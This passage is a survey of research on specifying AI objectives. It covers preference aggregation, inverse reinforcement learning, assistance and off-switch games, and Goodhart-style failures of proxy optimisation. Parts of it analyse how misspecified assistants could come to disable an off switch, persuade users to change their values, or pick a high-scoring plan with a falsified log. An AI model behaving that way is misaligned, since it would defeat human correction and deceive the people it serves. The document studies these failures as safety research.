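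Spizzirri has a similar objection to partial orderings. When the system acts, it must pick one of the remaining policies by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human to decide. An arbitrary choice seems harmless when all the remaining policies are acceptable, such as two good care plans, but it is a serious problem when one of them is permanent bed rest.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI agents must be able to handle both incomplete preferences and "non-Archimedean" ones, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. A designer could use non-Archimedean preferences to express the view that no reduction in falls justifies tying a resident to a bed, but somebody would still have to decide which goods get this priority.

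### Whether anyone can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can fully specify even what an AI system should avoid, though this might seem easier than specifying what it should pursue. Young takes examples from medicine, where doctors have tried to "do no harm" for over two thousand years. A surgeon may amputate a limb to save a life. Chemotherapy may prolong a patient's life but make it worse. In an emergency, a doctor may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries.

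Young also offers an impossibility theorem. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and S a written specification. The entropy H(O) measures how much information it takes to know the true classification, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of this the specification provides. The theorem is that

$$I(O;S)<H(O)$$

so the specification always leaves something out. According to the proof sketch, O is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks.

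This step assumes most of the conclusion. The rules of chess are external to a chess program, yet a program can identify every checkmate correctly. Young would need a separate reason why harm is different. The theorem also assumes that every situation has a true classification, so even a sound proof would show only that people cannot write the target down completely, not that there is no target.

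The medical examples are more convincing than the theorem. The amputation shows that a list of harmful acts will not work, because the same operation can injure one patient and rescue another. A formula that compares what happens with and without the operation could distinguish the two cases. The emergency is harder, because the doctor must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with a severe injury. Suppose each moderate injury, left untreated, reduces a patient's well-being by 10 points, and the severe one by 40. If the doctor treats the five, the total loss is 40 and one person bears all of it. If the doctor treats the one, the total is 50, but nobody loses more than 10. Minimising total harm favours treating the five, while minimising the worst individual harm favours treating the one. Both are well-defined formal objectives, so the difficulty here is choosing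 between them.

### Three residents and a vote

An objective is harder to write when it has to reflect the values of more than one person. Suppose three residents each score three plans for their afternoons from 0 to 10.

| | Walk | Exercise class | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Cara | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 14 |

The residents could instead vote on two plans at a time, without using the totals. Ann and Cara prefer the walk to the class, Ann and Ben prefer the class to rest, and Ben and Cara prefer rest to the walk, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but no utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because the walk would have to score higher than itself.

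The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can always meet three mild conditions. The conditions are that the rule respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and does not simply copy one person's ranking. Gabriel concludes from such results that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions about how to combine people's views.

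A reward model always produces a consistent ranking, because it gives every answer a number. It therefore has to misrepresent the cycle. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, describe the standard training method, in which the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where r is the learned score. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair of plans, the best fit gives all three plans the same score, although two thirds of the residents prefer one plan to the other in every pair.

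Now suppose nobody compares the walk with rest. The model learns odds of 2 to 1 for the walk over the class, and 2 to 1 for the class over rest. The formula multiplies these odds, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, for the walk over rest, when the true share is one third. The ranking the system learns to optimise therefore depends on which comparisons the developers asked for.

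The problem extends beyond cycles this neat, which may be rare in real data. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues, who showed that standard methods for aggregating preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency axioms. A guarantee about a reward model's score therefore applies to one particular compromise between people, which may lack properties that most of them would expect of a fair one.

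Sahoo and colleagues give the example of a direct, assertive answer that raters in San Francisco find helpful and raters in Tokyo find harmful. They argue that training cannot be representative, tractable and robust at the same time. However, they define "representative" as being close to the average score across the population, which assumes that people's scores share a common scale. Their argument, if correct, shows that this average is hard to learn, but not that it is the right target.

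Using scores avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that use only rankings. The walk has the highest total score. But if the staff multiply Ben's scores by 1.5 because he feels more strongly than the others, the class wins by 21 to 18, although nobody's ranking has changed. A group target can exist, but it depends on a decision about how to compare strength of feeling between people.

### Choosing a target

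Großmann separates three problems of specification. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target can change over time.

Großmann illustrates missing knowledge with an AI system that helps a drug company optimise an interaction between proteins. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen may later turn out to rely on a similar interaction, and the same capability could then help someone do harm. The missing knowledge is about the world, so the problem would be just as serious if everyone agreed on a formula for human values.

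The normative problem is which formula to use. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets, which can conflict even for one person, such as a resident who says, "Leave me in my chair."

| Target | What the assistant does | One of Gabriel's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Leaves her there, all day if necessary | Too literal |
| Expressed intentions | Leaves her until after lunch, as she meant | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
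| Revealed preferences | Offers a walk, because she usually accepts | People sometimes choose what harms them |
| Informed preferences | Does what she would ask for if she were rational and knew the risks of sitting | Rational, informed people can still want harmful things |
| Interests | Encourages her to walk because it is good for her | Trade-offs between people remain open |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | People disagree about whose values to use, and which |

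Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory probably could not persuade everyone else with evidence and reason. He considers three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for principles that different traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. They would probably want AI to be safe, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or discussion.

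None of these yields a complete formula. Rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found agreement on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean.

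Großmann replies that a fair process only moves the problem, because people must make a normative choice when they define the process. But the move may still help, since families who disagree about wine at dinner may accept a vote by the residents' council. The process then provides a target that people have reason to accept, even if nobody can prove it is correct.

### Values that change with the system

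Großmann argues that an AI system may change the values by which people judge it, an effect he calls "performative target shift". For example, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. A system that was too independent by the old standards could then become acceptable, partly because of its own influence on those standards.

Suppose the care-home residents would give a plan with daily walks 80 points and a sedentary plan 40. After a year of gentle persuasion from the assistant, they would give the sedentary plan 90. The plan with walks scores higher if the objective uses the residents' original values. But if it uses the values they hold at the end of each plan, the sedentary plan scores higher, 90 to 80, and the assistant has a reason to persuade them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a system that collects rewards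 across many users' instructions, which can gain more reward by talking people into requests that are easier to satisfy.

Original values are not always the right standard, however. Großmann points out that views on gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago are now widely considered unacceptable, and a system committed to them would have resisted the change. Later values can also be the wrong standard. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives may learn to want less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a third option, leaving futures with different instructions unranked so the system has no reason to prefer one set of instructions to another. The same idea could apply to futures in which people have different values, but the system would then have no reason to prevent a change for the worse. Each of these options can be written as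 a formal rule, but somebody still has to choose among them.

### What remains of the target

Preferential gaps and voting cycles show that some targets do not exist, because no complete score can exactly represent a person's incomplete preferences and no score can represent majority preferences that form a cycle. The is-ought gap, the medical emergency, the conflicts between Gabriel's six targets and the effects of AI on values instead support the conclusion that several targets are possible and people must choose one on moral grounds.

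How much this choice weakens a guarantee depends on how far the acceptable targets differ. Suppose that two of them never differ by more than δ on any policy, and that the written objective is within ε of one of them. It is then within ε + δ of the other, so the earlier bound on the loss becomes

$$2(\varepsilon+\delta)+\eta$$

With ε = 2, η = 1 and δ = 3, people who hold the first target lose at most 5 points out of 100, and those who hold the second lose at most 11. People who disagree slightly can therefore share one guarantee, but Ann and Ben can't, because they put the walk at opposite ends of the scale.

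## Defining the objective through people's behaviour or reflection

An objective can be definite before anyone has written it out. "The weight of this parcel" picks out one number even if nobody has weighed the parcel. Researchers have tried to define human values in a similarly indirect way, either as the goals that best explain people's behaviour or as the conclusions people would reach after enough reflection. A successful definition of this kind would supply the reward function that the theorems take as input, and people would only have to agree on the definition.

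### Inferring goals from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. The simplest is that they always choose the best option. A common alternative is that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose better options but make random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake. The formula for reward models in the last section also treats raters as noisily rational.

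Many real mistakes are systematic. Suppose a care-home resident can either telephone her daughter after supper or watch television. She would much rather talk to her daughter, but she wrongly believes that her calls are a nuisance, so she watches television every evening. A method that assumes mistakes are random will treat a hundred such evenings as overwhelming evidence that she prefers television, and more evenings like these will only strengthen that wrong conclusion.

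Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks even this easy version remains wide open in general. An AI system could use the table to imitate the resident perfectly, but then it would choose television too. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair".

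Standard machine learning cannot produce this model, because it selects models for predictive accuracy, and the table already predicts everything. Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue.

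### Why the same behaviour fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this difficulty as a theorem. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which is everything that turns her goals into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so watching the person for longer would not help.

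At least four pairs fit the resident's choice.

| How she chooses | Reward for television | Reward for the call | What an assistant should arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Television |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | The call |
| Takes television whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Wants the call but thinks she is a nuisance | 0 | 1 | The call |

An assistant that believed she always takes the lowest reward would happen to be right about the call, but it would also withhold her breakfast, because she eats breakfast every morning.

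The theorem generalises the table. A planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy can connect any policy to any reward function, so behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. Caution does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always arranges television, its regret could be 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst case to 1, and no policy can lower it further.

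The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program for any pair (p, R) becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply p to R. A program for the policy becomes a program for the indifferent pair, written $(p_\pi,0)$, if we add an instruction to ignore all rewards. So

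$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+c_2\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of these short instructions. The indifferent pair is therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Similar reasoning covers a person who takes the highest reward, when the reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and the reverse of this pair.

Simplicity also fails to settle whether the resident wants something or wants to avoid it. Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then

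$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the reversal adds very little to the program. If R is what the resident really wants, a system that optimises −R will aim for the outcomes she most wants to avoid. The earlier bound on the loss gives no protection here, because −R is about as far from R as an objective can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include precise facts about bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is less convincing than the theorem, because a reasonable explanation may be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Similarly, the laws of physics and the initial state of the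 universe contain information missing from a bare list of events, yet they may be the shortest way to generate that list.

But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Suppose an observer halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit in its program. A ten-bit difference between the explanations with R and −R would then give odds of about a thousand to one, but the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter.

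Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, care-home staff might assume that what a resident says when she is calm and well informed is good evidence of what she wants. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought gap.

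### A penalty for contrived explanations

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour cannot reveal a utility function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a measure of how far a policy is the policy of an agent with goals. If we hold the agent's beliefs fixed and leave out some technical details, the measure is

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U}\Big[\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U)\Big]$$

where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U. The first term is the length of the shortest program that could match the person's success at U, so it is large when she pursues U skilfully. The second term subtracts the length of U itself, which penalises contrived goals. The natural candidates for her utility function are those that come close to the maximum.

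Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the resident's policy, though the real figure would be far larger. The goal "do exactly what she does" also takes about 1,000 bits to state, and only her own policy achieves it, so it scores about 0. If her utility is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well and the score is also about 0. Suppose her real goals take 200 bits to state and the shortest program that matches her success at them takes 700. Those goals score 500. The opposite goals also take about 200 bits to state, but she does so badly at them that a program of a few bits could match her, so they score about −200.

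This deals well with the degenerate explanations, including the reversed one, but it assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which is a mild normative assumption. The measure may also treat a regular error as a preference. The resident misses the calls she wants, so a program that made the calls could be careless about everything else and still match her overall success. Adding "likes television after supper" to her goals takes only a few bits and removes this room for carelessness, which may raise the score.

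Kosoy points out a related difficulty. An observer can presumably infer a person's utility function almost perfectly only as the measure goes to infinity, but in that limit the person already acts optimally, so nobody can improve on her decisions. For a real person, the errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing those goals more effectively.

Even in the limit, the goals may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around every possible history one function is a rescaled version of the other. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges in a later note that this is false as stated, but adds that other versions might be true. One counterexample pairs a utility function with a copy that is set to zero after some action the policy never takes. The policy is optimal for both functions, but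 they assign different values to what would follow that action.

Letting utility depend only on what the agent observes doesn't fix the problem either. Let k be the number of good observations before the first bad one, and compare the utilities $1-2^{-k}$ and $1-3^{-k}$. Under plausible assumptions about the agent's beliefs, the same policy is best for both. But $1-3^{-k}$ approaches 1 faster as k grows, so no single rescaling turns one utility into the other. Other possible fixes are to require that the policy would still be optimal after actions it never takes, or to compare the utility functions only along the path the agent actually follows.

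Comparing goals only along that path would not be enough for a capable assistant. People want one partly because it can do things they never could, and their own behaviour may not show how much they would value the results.

### Assistance games

A system that only watches people can't ask them questions, but in an assistance game a person and an AI assistant both act in the same environment. They share a reward function that only the person knows. Researchers introduced these games as "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014 and as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) measures the pair's joint performance by their average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at each step depends on the state of the environment, the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ, the information about the goal that only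 the person has. A designer supplies a list of possible values of θ, a probability for each, and a model of how people with each goal behave. The assistant's best policy is then mathematically well defined, even though the assistant isn't told the true θ. The designer still needs a model of human error, because the assistant uses it to interpret what people do.

The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether an assistant would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a robot three options. It can carry out a plan at once, which is worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide. The robot is uncertain about U, but the human knows it. A rational human allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0, so asking is worth

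$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. Asking is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The robot leaves the decision to the human because the human's choice contains information about U, not because it was built to defer.

Suppose an assistant plans to move a resident to another room, which is worth either 10 points or −20 to her. If it thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the move is good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Asking a rational resident first is worth 8, because she stops only the bad moves. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only when e is below one third.

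| Probability that the move is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if she makes no mistakes | Asking is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The guarantee therefore weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the assistant is certain of U, asking is optimal only if the human is rational. This can be the right result. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the assistant's confidence has to be justified, and the theorem takes it as given.

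### When the true objective is missing from the list

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the role of the designer's list explicit. In this version, "Nature" picks the value of the plan from a known probability distribution, and the robot is uncertain which value Nature picked. The robot treats any value outside the distribution as impossible.

Suppose the designers of the care-home assistant thought only about health and convenience, so every reward function on the list gives the move a value between 2 and 10. But the resident shared her room with her late husband, and leaving it is worth −20 to her, so she presses the switch. Under every hypothesis on the list, pressing it would be irrational, so the assistant can only interpret the press as a mistake. If it expected such mistakes in advance, it would calculate that disabling the switch was better. More observations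 do not fix this, because they can only shift probability between hypotheses that are all wrong.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs scenarios in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) where errors in the parameterised reward function remove the system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems that would obey these commands under weaker assumptions, for example if programmers had correctly implemented one small, verified module. Such a module would be easier to check than a whole probability distribution over human goals.

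*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent is "shutdown aligned" if four conditions hold: the agent can work out the relevant hidden variable from its observations, it controls whether it shuts down, the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent knows what the human has observed. The resident's assistant fails the first condition if the hidden variable includes her attachment to the room. Even an assistant with a complete list could fail the fourth, since residents and staff see many things that its sensors don't detect.

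Researchers also disagree about whether an assistant should treat a shutdown command as evidence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Milli and colleagues as viewing this as desirable and Carey as viewing it as a flaw. Each view seems reasonable in different cases. An assistant with a good model of a confused resident may serve her better by overruling some of her commands, but people most need the off switch when the assistant's model is bad.

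### Attempts at a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, largely because most blocks that an uninformed assistant places are wrong. Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

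With a simulated human, the resulting assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. It also learned from corrections. If a participant removed one extra block from a wall that was too high, the assistant would remove the rest.

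The experiment also tested models of human behaviour. Even in a simple building game, models that assumed nearly optimal choices predicted people badly. One of them completed 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real participants completed 42 per cent. The best model for training assistants combined planning with imitation of recorded play by five people, a small amount of data that greatly improved the model.

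This is good evidence that an assistant can handle an enormous number of possible goals, but much weaker evidence about human values. Every goal in the experiment was an exact arrangement of blocks, and a program could score each move during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as goals and a second model to judge success. The guarantee would then depend on that judge as well as the assistant.

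Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide the first efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games with a proof of performance. In each of T rounds, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees only this action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The two have no common language at first, so the human's actions must earn reward and also serve as signals. The theorem limits

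$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\,\mathrm{OPT}_T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t,\qquad \alpha=1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.63$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round t and $\mathrm{OPT}_T$ is the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero or below. For example, if the best pair would average 0.9 points a round, the guaranteed long-run average is about 0.57. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the rate improves to about $\sqrt{T}$.

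The factor of 0.63 is the best that any efficient algorithm can guarantee, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The earlier regret bounds compared the learner with the best policy itself, so this guarantee is weaker, even though the human and the assistant want exactly the same thing.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about people. It assumes that the set of possible preferences is finite and that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. It also assumes that the human follows a particular learning algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after each round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore solve a coordination problem between two parties, one of whom can already score every outcome correctly. In the care home, someone would have to report after each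 decision how good it really was for the resident.

### What people would conclude after reflection

One could ask what a person would conclude if she could correct her own mistakes, instead of trying to separate her goals from them. Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity", and Christiano proposed a way to formalise it in 2012. His definition starts with detailed recordings of a person and uses the simplest programs that reproduce them as a mathematical model of how she would respond to new situations. It then places the modelled person in a simulated environment with an enormous amount of time and computing power, where she can study, consult others and change her mind. The utility function she writes down at the end becomes the AI system's objective.

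Nobody has to run this simulation, because an AI system could act on its best estimate of what the modelled person would write. The trillionth digit of π was likewise a definite number before anyone calculated it, and people could have made sensible bets about it. Even if the details were uncertain, the system could assign a very low probability to the modelled person wanting permanent bed rest for everyone in a care home.

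The formal part of this proposal is impressive because the recordings and the rules of the simulated environment together define a complete objective. The proposal also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since it only has to predict what the person would write, without splitting her behaviour into goals and errors. Its normative assumption is that her conclusion is the right target.

There are several reasons to doubt this assumption. The recordings come from ordinary life, so a model that fits them may still be wrong about how she would behave after a thousand years of study. Such long reflection might also damage her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions. Two simulations that differ only in their reading lists could therefore end with different utility functions. If these functions always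 give similar scores, the difference adds only a small δ to the earlier bound, but nobody has shown that they would.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. The target is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further in one another's company. The AI system should act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky did not define the extrapolation mathematically or specify exactly how much agreement would be enough. The proposal also assumes that better-informed people would agree on enough to guide action. That seems plausible for curing painful diseases, but much less so for the conflicts between liberty and equality discussed in the last section.

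Kosoy's "superimitation" defines the objective through a person's behaviour, but aims for a system that pursues her goals much better than she does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a system that considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it uses the agency measure to find every agent, then identifies the user by her causal connection to the system. For example, the user might sit in a room where she sees everything the system displays while a camera records her, which creates a much tighter causal loop than the system has with anyone else. The system discards hypotheses with no user or more than one, infers the user's utility function in the others, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

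The inference uses only the user's life before the system starts to affect her. This removes the incentive to persuade residents to want less, which arose earlier when the objective used their later values. But if the user later has good reasons to change her mind, the target changes only to the extent that her earlier self would have wanted.

Kosoy describes superimitation as an informal approach to creating a rigorous protocol. A proof would need the theory of the agency measure to succeed. It would also rely on a conjecture that two agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence reach similar conclusions, which would keep the system's beliefs from drifting away from the user's. An earlier version could also ignore a user's wish that certain computations not run. Kosoy has since reported a seemingly satisfactory solution to this and renamed the proposal "computational superimitation".

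The main assumption about people is that each is approximately one agent with one utility function. Kosoy defends this by comparing it to the sun's centre of mass. Physicists cannot say exactly which particles belong to the sun, so its centre of mass is not perfectly well defined, but it is still useful in astronomy. This is a fair defence of approximation in general. But every reasonable way to draw the sun's boundary gives nearly the same centre of mass, whereas the resident's evenings in front of the television could mean either that she enjoys them or that she would rather be talking to her daughter.

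## What optimisation does to a slightly wrong objective

Suppose one of these methods yields an objective that agrees with people's values in most situations. A system that optimises this proxy can still do badly, because it searches for the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

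Some slightly wrong objectives become more useful the harder a system optimises them, while others become useless or harmful. The result depends mainly on the pattern of the objective's errors and on what it leaves out.

### The best of 100 care plans

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n candidates, scores each one and uses the highest-scoring one. Developers often do this with language models, and the method makes the effect of errors easy to calculate.

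Suppose the care-home assistant drafts 100 care plans. Let V be a plan's true value and X the proxy's error, so the plan's score is U = V + X. Both V and X follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average true value of a plan with a known score, which in this case is

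$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u=\frac{u}{2}$$

The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The highest of 100 independent standard normal numbers averages about 2.51, which means that the highest score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Half of this is true value, so the chosen plan is on average

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 2.51}{2}\approx 1.77$$

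standard deviations better than a typical plan. A perfect proxy would have achieved 2.51. The assistant therefore gets about 70 per cent of the possible gain, even though half the variance in its scores is noise. Anyone who takes the score of 3.55 literally will be disappointed, but they should still use the plan. Gao and colleagues call this kind of disappointment "regressional Goodhart", and point out that it can never make the true value fall as the score rises.

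### Errors with heavy tails

That result relies on large errors being extremely rare. A standard normal error exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ plans. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for every x from 1 upwards. Then one plan in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Errors like these have a heavy tail, which roughly means that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows.

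A plan that scores 100 almost certainly does so because of an enormous error rather than an enormous true value, so the score contains almost no information about how good the plan is. With this distribution, a plan with a high score u has an average true value of about 3/u. The highest score among n candidates grows in proportion to √n, so considering more candidates lowers the average true value of the chosen plan.

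| Number of plans | Gain with a perfect proxy | Gain with normal error | Gain with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | about 0.003 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a system that accepts only plans with a score of at least t, and then let t rise. If V and X are independent, X has a heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

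$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. The paper also proves the opposite result for light tails. If extreme errors become rare fast enough, errors are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit.

Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but has normal errors with variance 4 for plans within one standard deviation of the mean. These errors average zero at every level of true value, so the proxy is unbiased. But almost all the highest scores now go to ordinary plans with large errors, and the accepted plans end up no more than one standard deviation better than average, however high the threshold. (The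 paper gives the limit as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1.)

### Low average error and high regret

A developer can estimate a reward model's average error from a sample of cases, but the earlier bound of 2ε + η on the loss requires a limit on the error for every policy.

To see the difference, take the earlier policy C, permanent bed rest with a falsified log, which is worth 10 points but scores 95. Suppose that one of the assistant's drafts in 10,000 is policy C, two in 100 are good plans worth 90 points, and the rest are ordinary plans worth 50. The proxy scores every draft correctly except C. Its root-mean-square error is then

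$$\sqrt{\frac{85^2}{10{,}000}}=0.85$$

or less than one point. Best-of-n selection with this proxy gives the following results.

| Number of drafts | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 20 | 63 |
| 200 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 39 |
| 100,000 | 10 |

More drafts help at first because a good plan is more likely to appear among them. They eventually do harm because policy C becomes likely to appear too, and it always has the highest score.

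Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this risk is general. Let ε be the root-mean-square (RMS) error over the original policy's answers. For any n, there is a case in which best-of-n selection has a regret of about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is possible because a mistake on one answer in n adds only 1/n of its square to the mean squared error, so it can be as large as ε√n without pushing the RMS error above ε. If a system draws n answers, they will probably include one with that mistake. An RMS error of 0.85 is consistent with a mistake of 8.5 points on one draft in 100, or of 85 points on one draft in 10,000.

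Low training error does not guarantee low regret, because training weights each mistake by how often the original policy produces the cases where it occurs, while optimisation selects for the mistakes that raise the score most. Collecting more examples from the same source may therefore not help much.

### What the objective leaves out

An objective can also be wrong because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another.

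For example, suppose care-home staff have 10 hours a day, and the value of the day is the number of hours they spend preventing falls multiplied by the number they spend keeping residents company. At first they spend 2 hours on each and leave 6 unused, so the value is 2 × 2 = 4. The proxy counts only fall prevention. The assistant first puts the 6 spare hours into fall prevention, which raises the value to 8 × 2 = 16. It then moves the remaining hours from company to fall prevention, which lowers the value to 9 × 1 = 9 and then to 10 × 0 = 0, less than the initial 4.

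The theorem is that true value eventually falls below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above it must form a compact set.) Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result holds for every optimisation method and for any choice of attributes in the proxy, as long as more of each raises the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a system that recommends online content, where people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, the total value ends up negative.

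The second condition is substantial. If the law guaranteed residents two hours of company a day, the assistant would have to stop at 8 and 2, and the value would stay at 16. The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't imply that a little optimisation is harmful. Most of the initial improvement in the example came from using idle hours, which almost any reasonable proxy would have encouraged.

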